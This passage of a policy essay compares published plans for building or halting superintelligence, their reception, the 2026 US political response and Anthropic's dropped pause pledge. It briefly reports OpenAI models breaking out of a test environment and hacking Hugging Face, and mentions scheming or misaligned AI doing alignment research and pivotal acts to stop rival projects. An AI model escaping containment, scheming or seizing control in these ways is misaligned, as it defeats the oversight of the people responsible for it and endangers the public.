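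Plan A would have companies publish nearly all their research, whereas MIRI's agreement would stop much of that research. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors could interview these researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Work on self-driving cars and other narrow applications could continue.

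The coalition would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then use other means to disrupt a project. Scher and colleagues also considered getting rid of existing chips, since a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using today's AI. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. An appendix describes a version that governments could introduce in stages.

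### What MIRI says about building later

MIRI does not want a permanent ban, and writes in a footnote to its communications strategy that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions but leave the details open. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over several years and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also need strong controls on misuse and a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution".

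So even MIRI's plan for stopping may end with somebody building superintelligence. But the paper describes that project only in one item on a list of possible conditions. Yudkowsky's checklist could supply some of the missing detail, since it applies to any project.

The condition about a track record may be especially hard to meet. During the halt, researchers could study existing models and train new ones within the limit, but nobody would be building anything close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more capable systems, when people could not recover from a failure. Years of success with less capable models would therefore be weak evidence about a superintelligence, and somebody would still have to decide when to take the risk of building one.

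In a footnote to the 2024 strategy, MIRI reported that Soares and Yudkowsky both preferred another route, in which people first enhance human intelligence and then leave alignment to the smarter people who result. This approach has a practical advantage for governments, because regulators may struggle to tell when it has become safe to build more capable AI but could much more easily recognise success in enhancing people.

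### The last phase of *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024 after looking for a comprehensive plan against extinction from AI and finding none. In the first of the plan's three phases, countries pass laws and set up institutions that should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states. ControlAI wanted countries to coordinate this response and warned of the dangers of imposing one unilaterally, so its position is much closer to Critch's than to that of advocates of a pivotal act.

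In the last phase, "Flourishing", humanity would use the time to develop a science of intelligence, ways to measure it and methods for engineering AI that is safe by design. The plan's summary describes these as the foundations for "transformative AI under human control". The summary gives the aim and the research that should come first, but not who would build the AI, how it would be tested or when it would be built, so this is a plan for preparing to build.

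| Proposal | How long | AI progress in the meantime | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | As long as necessary, possibly decades | Stops for general AI, continues for narrow uses | Perhaps one project under global monitoring |
| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years | No superintelligence | Foundations for transformative AI under human control |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Until about 2040, or longer | Continues under a shared limit, then pauses | Aligned AI gets some powers, then superintelligence |

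People can describe such a plan by its first phase or its last. ControlAI introduced *A Narrow Path* as a plan to deal with extinction risk. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti discussed it on a Future of Life Institute podcast, and the episode's page, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024), called it "a roadmap to safe, transformative AI". Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who saw only the episode's title could easily expect instructions for building AI.

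### How a plan to build could do harm

Any plan for safe AGI includes a step in which somebody aligns the system. Putting that step in a schedule can make it look like a job that people know how to do. Hobbhahn's plan and both plans for Magma rely on AI systems to do much of the alignment research, and Scher and colleagues doubt that this will work. The first AGIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The AIs doing the research might also be misaligned. Scher and colleagues call relying on this approach "an irresponsible gamble", though they accept that it might succeed if developers were far more cautious than they are now.

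A plan could also give companies an excuse to race. The LessWrong post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes status-motivated people who have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. A plan from a respected nonprofit would help them justify racing, particularly if it lets every company decide that it is the responsible developer. But companies were racing before most of these plans appeared. The best historical evidence for the worry is Wei Dai's claim that MIRI's early ambition to build AI inspired DeepMind and OpenAI, though Steven Byrnes doubted that this had sped up the race.

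Published plans for building AGI safely could also make governments less likely to agree to a halt. MIRI expects most laws meant to prevent extinction to be "ground down into ineffective compromises". If one safety organisation asks a minister for a worldwide halt and another offers a list of precautions for AI companies, the minister will probably find the precautions much easier to accept. MIRI also asks for smaller measures, such as the off switch, but those make a later halt easier, while precautions for a company building AGI may make a halt seem unnecessary.

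One answer is that organisations calling for a halt need to explain what would follow it. Governments will want to know what they are waiting for before they give up a valuable technology, and without an answer they may restart development when they get tired of waiting. Some work on this exists. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, for example, divides the transition into four phases, and the first lasts until AI roughly triples the labour going into AI research.

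The other answer is that some developers will not stop. Scher and colleagues admit that governments won't adopt their agreement right away. In the meantime, people at AI companies will have to decide how to train and test their models. If safety organisations refuse to advise them until a halt is in force, they will make those decisions with less help.

The objection matters much more to a campaigner who thinks a halt is likely than to someone who thinks it is hopeless. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% with a halt and 50% without one, and that publishing a good plan for building AGI reduces the second figure to 45%. If a halt has a 10% chance, the total risk without the plan is 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 50% = 46%. Even if publishing the plan eliminated any chance of a halt, the risk would fall to 45%. But if a halt has a 50% chance, the total risk starts at 30%,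 and the plan does harm if it lowers the chance of a halt by more than about seven percentage points.

### Working on both

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* appeared in October 2025, after Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, divided the AI safety community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race. The post argues that this division would push apart people who could support each other. In its version, Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later, and Plan 2 is to make the transition go as well as possible if the race continues. Someone can expect little from one plan and still be glad that others are working on it.

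The writer expects alignment to be very hard and was moving from alignment research to Plan 1. The writer claims that Plan 2 receives far more funding, so even people who have more hope in Plan 2 may do more good by giving an extra dollar to Plan 1. The post gives no figures. A commenter supported the general reasoning, arguing that people should decide where to put their effort based more on what others are neglecting than on which outcome seems most likely.

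Another commenter replied that there is a direct trade-off, because people who are not trying to stop the race will want the developers they consider careful to go faster. A third, who was working mainly on coordination but also wanted faster progress on alignment, described sincere reasons for preferring Plan 2: a long pause might become unstable or create a stifling bureaucracy, and world leaders might refuse to act until they see a frightening demonstration, which would require someone to build the AI.

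Whether the two plans conflict depends on the advice. Better security at an AI company makes its models harder to steal, which helps if the race continues and also makes a halt easier to enforce. Ways of catching a scheming model would be useful before a halt, and afterwards to whoever builds AI. But Clymer's advice that Magma scale its models aggressively until AI speeds up its research is hard to combine with a campaign for limits on training, since Magma would be building the systems the campaign is meant to prevent.

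## Who used the plans, and when a plan is taken for a commitment

Clymer's advice and MIRI's campaign would push a company like Magma in opposite directions, but only if somebody there acted on them. Ten of the documents differ in who would have to act and when.

| Document | Form | Addressed to | Condition | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's six-dimension checklist | Grading standard | Researchers choosing a project, and the projects | Someone runs an AGI project | Any project |
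| Arbital's pivotal-act articles | Definitions and advice | Nobody named | Someone can build a limited AGI | Unnamed "operators" |
| Karnofsky on Magma | Playbook | AI companies, through a fictional one | Transformative AI is about a year away | Magma |
| Clymer on Magma | Ordered plan with three endings | Responsible developers, through a fictional one | AI speeds up Magma's research | Magma |
| Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan | Ranked list of measures | AGI companies | AGI by 2027, with three months' delay at most | The developer |
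| Greenblatt's Plans A to E | Set of contingency plans | People working on AI risk | A given level of political will | Governments, a company or a small team |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features | List of institutions and procedures | The US government | The government centralises AGI development | The project and its Board |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Scenario | The US and Chinese governments | None | Both governments |
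| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Draft treaty | Governments | None | A coalition led by the US and China |
| *A Narrow Path* | Policy plan in three phases | Governments | None | Many countries |

The last three documents have no condition because their writers want governments to act now. The documents also differ in how their writers guarded against misreading and in what happened to them afterwards. "None known" means that there is no known public evidence of use, so a company or ministry could still have used the document privately.

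| Document | Disclaimer | Known use | Known misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's checklist | Reminders that it dates from 2017 | Reading lists for AI companies | None known |
| Pivotal-act articles | None about who would act | The term spread through the field | Readers took them as MIRI's plan for itself |
| Karnofsky on Magma | The company is fictional | A detailed reply by two readers | None known |
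| Clymer on Magma | "Informal" summary of a worldview | None known | None known |
| Hobbhahn's plan | Written in a personal capacity | A contest for better plans linked to it | None known |
| Greenblatt's plans | Risk estimates for each plan | AI 2040 has its own set of lettered plans | Critics thought they treated political will as fixed |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's features | Takes no position on centralisation | None known | None known |
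| AI 2040: Plan A | "Primarily a recommendation, not a prediction" | Cotra measured a weaker plan against it | Some readers judged it as a forecast |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Admits that the political will is missing | None known | None known |
| *A Narrow Path* | None in its summary | Podcast discussion | None known, though one episode title invites it |

### Who has adopted any of them

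No developer or government has publicly adopted any of the ten plans. Most of the known users work in the same small field as the writers. Greenblatt helped write AI 2040, for example, so its use of lettered plans is hardly independent evidence that others took up his idea.

Non-developers pay more attention to developers' plans than developers pay to theirs. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after AI 2040, Larsen (2026) invited people to write rival scenarios. He linked to proposals from OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the White House and outsiders, and said that nobody had publicly worked through any of them as a scenario in nearly as much depth. Kokotajlo did not expect the companies to take the same interest in Plan A. According to tportal, he predicted that they wouldn't like having to give the public access to advanced models that they now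 use only for internal testing.

The best-documented success for outsiders is a template that isn't in the table. In 2023 Karnofsky, who did not yet work for a developer, spent months helping with efforts to get AI companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, a kind of safety framework. Anthropic adopted the first one that September. GovAI reports that frameworks of this kind later became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that he had wanted the companies' voluntary practices to become a floor for regulation if political will turned out to be strong.

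So outsiders can influence developers and, through them, legislators. It probably helped that a company could fill in the template and publish the result under its own name. An executive would find it much harder to sign Clymer's plan, which includes letting competitors overtake the company.

Ideas have also reached developers when the people who wrote about them took jobs there. Karnofsky led the third version of Anthropic's policy, and the company's justification for that policy now includes his argument about inaction risk. Nobody has shown that his colleagues read his Magma post, but they did not need to, because he was leading the work himself.

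### The crisis of 2026

Kokotajlo hoped that when an American president eventually panicked about AI, people would already be discussing something like Plan A. AI 2040 was well timed, if having a plan ready matters in a crisis. It appeared on 9 July 2026, the same month that OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Four days later Amodei called on companies to slow down.

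Outsiders can show that a government drew on a plan if the government cites it, if one of the plan's writers helped make the policy, or if the policy contains a detail with no other likely source. Resemblance alone is weak evidence here, because many people had been recommending audits, hotlines and talks with China.

The US–China dialogue is a weaker case for Plan A than it first appears, because the "super intelligence" in its name is President Trump's new term for AI in general. The White House announced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese announcement calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" but otherwise nearly matches the American one (both are quoted in ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And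 China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Under both, the countries would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the talks as a dialogue on "SI". He said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He did not mention counting chips, capping abilities or publishing research, which are the distinctive parts of Plan A. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, expanded "SI" to "superintelligence", so its readers could easily think that the two countries had started negotiating over AI smarter than people, as Plan A recommends.

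A recommendation from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, comes closer. Before the summit, IFP advised the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress, and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Bessent's exchange on testing resembles the advice on guidelines, but he announced nothing like the work on verification. Senator Chris Van Hollen had also called for an urgent dialogue with China on guardrails and testing, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026). Because several people had asked for much the same thing, we can't tell from the result which of them, if any, the government listened to.

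Trump and Xi also agreed in November that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, Bessent told CNBC. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that neither government put this in writing. If anything, the agreement conflicts with Plan A, in which governments eventually give aligned AI the final say over nuclear weapons.

The White House accord of 29 September is no easier to trace to a published plan. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies signed it and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Hastings-Woodhouse had recommended auditors and a board, but outside audits were already among the most popular measures in GovAI's 2023 survey. Even if an official did read her report, the accord is voluntary and leaves out the binding powers from Congress that would have made her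 advice effective.

### What reached Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules, and make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The bill resembles MIRI's draft agreement and *A Narrow Path*, but its official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), cites neither and defines the banned systems differently. MIRI would limit the number of operations used in training, which inspectors can estimate before anybody knows what the model can do. The bill bans systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", so somebody would have to test a system or predict its abilities to know whether it was illegal.

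Sanders did say that the penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, were based on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that one of them, Swante Scholz, added that he was not speaking for Google DeepMind.

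Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, resembles MIRI's plans mainly in its name. Two members of Congress introduced it days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require each developer to be able to shut down its own most powerful models, whereas MIRI's "off switch" is for governments. A country could pass it and still be unable to stop a company from training the next model.

The clearest connection between a plan and the government's response is Kokotajlo himself, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The spoken testimony in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) made two immediate recommendations. He wanted much more transparency from AI companies, and complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and spend only six days on its premises. He also wanted companies to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates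 that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested reducing that to, for example, 10%.

Both recommendations would serve the same aims as Plan A, but he didn't mention Plan A in the talk or propose a deal with China. The senators had other reasons to hear him, since he used to work at OpenAI and the subcommittee's chairman was investigating the Hugging Face attack. His appearance shows that the leader of the Plan A project got access to legislators during the crisis, but not that they used the plan.

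In mid-September, the Straits Times found "no shortage of proposals" in the US House but none close to becoming law. Coxon's resignation seems to have got more attention than any of the long documents. A policy adviser said in the Hindustan Times article that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time.

Plan A also assumes a president who wants a deal to slow AI down. Trump has declared that the United States opposes anything to "control or stifle" the technology, although at the APEC summit in November he said that people had to watch it and be careful, VOA reports. He could veto a bill even though Democrats won the midterm elections. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), they will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even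 with every Democrat in favour, an override would need up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin therefore starts with measures that both parties might support, such as making companies protect their models from theft and tightening controls on chip exports. His plan is less ambitious than Plan A, but it is designed around the politicians who hold office.

Defenders of the crisis argument can reply that the crisis hasn't come yet. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who studied a possible government AGI project, expect an "AI Chernobyl" to frighten Trump and Xi into negotiating directly. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026), their example is an attack that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million. Nothing that happened in the summer of 2026 was nearly that bad.

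This is a fair reply, but a defender could say the same after any crisis that didn't lead to the plan. It helps that the Harrises described in advance the kind of event they mean. They also say the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown doesn't exist yet. If they are right, a frightened president could accept all of Plan A and still be unable to enforce it. The events of 2026 therefore give the crisis argument little support, though they don't refute it.

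### How a condition gets lost

Most of the writers in the table said what someone else should do if something happened. Readers can miss that the advice was conditional, or that it was meant for someone else, in several ways.

The simplest way for a plan to be mistaken for a commitment is through partial quotation. Kaarel declines to recommend starting an AI Manhattan project, but the phrase "top recommendation for an AI manhattan project" sounds like support for one when quoted alone. People can also share a warning without its author's conclusion. On 22 November Alexandr Wang published an essay saying that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence. He asked researchers to leave the "default path" and develop technology that gives people more autonomy. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted the essay and called for Congress to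 pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was entitled to draw her own conclusion from his warning, but anyone who saw only her post might think he had asked for a ban.

Even saying little can mislead people. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky said he had no settled view on whether to campaign for any particular AI policy. He worried that people would take this for opposition to policies he might support, and wanted to make it less likely that he would "get confused for supporting or opposing something I don't".

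Readers can mistake a detailed plan for a commitment. Someone who has priced flights and booked time off work is probably going on holiday, so readers naturally suspect that someone who has worked out how to operate an AGI means to operate one. Philosophers of language call this kind of inference an implicature. Listeners work out what a speaker means partly from the fact that the speaker thought it worth saying. This inference can mislead experienced readers. In the 2025 dispute over MIRI's intentions, Habryka took Taylor's mention of the Arbital articles to mean that MIRI had planned to take over the world itself, although her next two sentences claimed only that MIRI had advised others to consider it.

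Readers who suspect that an organisation intends to build AGI can normally check what it does. A nonprofit that secretly meant to build AGI would need engineers and a great deal of computing power. MIRI's decision to keep its research private made this much harder to check, so people argued about the wording of old articles instead.

Writers' career moves also blur the difference between advice and intention. Karnofsky moved to Anthropic, and Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* before becoming chief AI officer at Meta, another developer. Neither move shows that the man was secretly writing as a developer. But the question of what a writer would do with an AGI is no longer purely hypothetical.

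### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy contained a real commitment. The first version, in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the original wording.

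The pledge was conditional, like any contingency plan, but it was also a commitment because "us" meant the company that trained the models, so other people could later check whether Anthropic had kept its word. The word "implicitly" left a little doubt about how firm the pledge was, but staff seem to have removed that doubt in conversation. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every discussion of the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment, unlike any vague promises about not advancing AI capabilities, and had said that people should hold the company to it.

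Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The new policy allows a more flexible response, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and rules for regular risk reports, some of which go to external reviewers. An appendix contains commitments about competitors. So Anthropic now separates its advice to others from its promises about itself within the same document.

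The company's main reason was competition. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had not been a core goal of his work on these policies, although many people had assumed it was. This is nearly the reverse of what happened to MIRI, when readers of the Arbital articles inferred an intention that the text never stated. Readers of Anthropic's policy correctly understood and believed what it said about pausing, then learned that one of its main supporters had cared more about other things. A company is still responsible for the promises it publishes, whatever its supporters privately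 hoped to achieve.

Critics disagreed about what Anthropic had done wrong. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that withdrawing a mistaken promise may be the right decision. He argued that doing so still has a downside, which depends on the circumstances, even if the promise was never a hard commitment. Others had expected Anthropic to weaken the policy and were more disappointed that Karnofsky treated the pressure to compete as something nobody could change.

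Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. In a comment on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader replied that they would gladly give him credit but first needed to see where he had said so in advance. The reader was sensibly asking for what Anthropic's critics already had, a dated text to compare with what happened.

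One participant in the debate doubted that the pledge alone would ever have caused a pause. In this view, a company would stop because it thought stopping was wise, for the same reasons that had led it to write the policy. That may be true, but the pledge still gave outsiders something to demand, and when Anthropic dropped it, they could say exactly what had changed and on what day.

They can keep doing so, because Anthropic publishes the old versions of its policy. By 26 May it had revised version 3.0 three times, and it supplied a marked-up comparison each time. It lists no comparison for version 3.0 itself, presumably because it rewrote the whole document. Anyone looking for the missing pledge therefore has to read version 3.0 alongside the previous version.

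### One sentence in four forms

Suppose a nonprofit thinks a company should not train a more powerful model while its current model hides mistakes from supervisors. The nonprofit could write this advice about a fictional company, address it to a real one, or add an explicit condition. A developer could promise to follow the same advice.

| Form | Sentence | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
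| Fictional company | "Magma should not train its next model while the current one hides its mistakes." | The writer thinks this is right for a company in Magma's position. The sentence says nothing about any real company's plans |
| Named addressee | "OpenAI should not train its next model while the current one hides its mistakes." | The writer wants OpenAI to do this and may criticise it for refusing. OpenAI has agreed to nothing |
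| Explicit "if" | "If OpenAI keeps trying to build AGI, which we oppose, it should not train its next model while the current one hides its mistakes." | The writer would prefer OpenAI to stop, and offers this as second best |
| First-person promise | "We will not train our next model while the current one hides its mistakes." | The speaker trains models, and others may hold it to this |

Losing the "if" does little harm here, because what remains is still advice to be careful. It does much more harm when the advice is to do something dangerous. "If you are going to build AGI anyway, use it to stop everyone else's" becomes a call for a pivotal act when someone quotes only the second half. Clymer's advice to scale aggressively can be misquoted in the same way, since it was meant only for a responsible developer, and only until AI sped up research. A writer can reduce the risk by repeating the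 condition in every sentence someone might quote, even if the prose gets clumsier.

A nonprofit that trains no models cannot usefully make the promise in the last row, but it can make promises about its own conduct, such as "We are not building AGI, and we will announce it here if that changes." A sentence like that at the top of the Arbital articles would have answered much of the later argument about MIRI, if MIRI was willing to say it and outsiders had some way to check it.

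Of the safeguards writers have used, setting the plan in a fictional company has the best record, since nobody is known to have mistaken either Magma plan for its writer's own intentions. But it also meant that no real company had to respond. Naming the addressee also worked for the AI Futures Project. These records are short, and some of the documents may have escaped misreading only because few people read them. Nobody yet knows whether Hastings-Woodhouse's statement of neutrality would stop an official who wanted a project from reading the document as support for one.

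Disclaimers about a document's purpose have worked less well. AI 2040's authors called it a recommendation, and Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that they had asked him to stress that the plan was provisional and that they would recommend moving faster or slower if the evidence changed. Some readers still judged it as a forecast, partly because of its title. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* has a similar problem, since readers can't tell from its title whether anyone should start the project. "If the US Government Builds AGI" would have made the condition clear even to people who read only the title.
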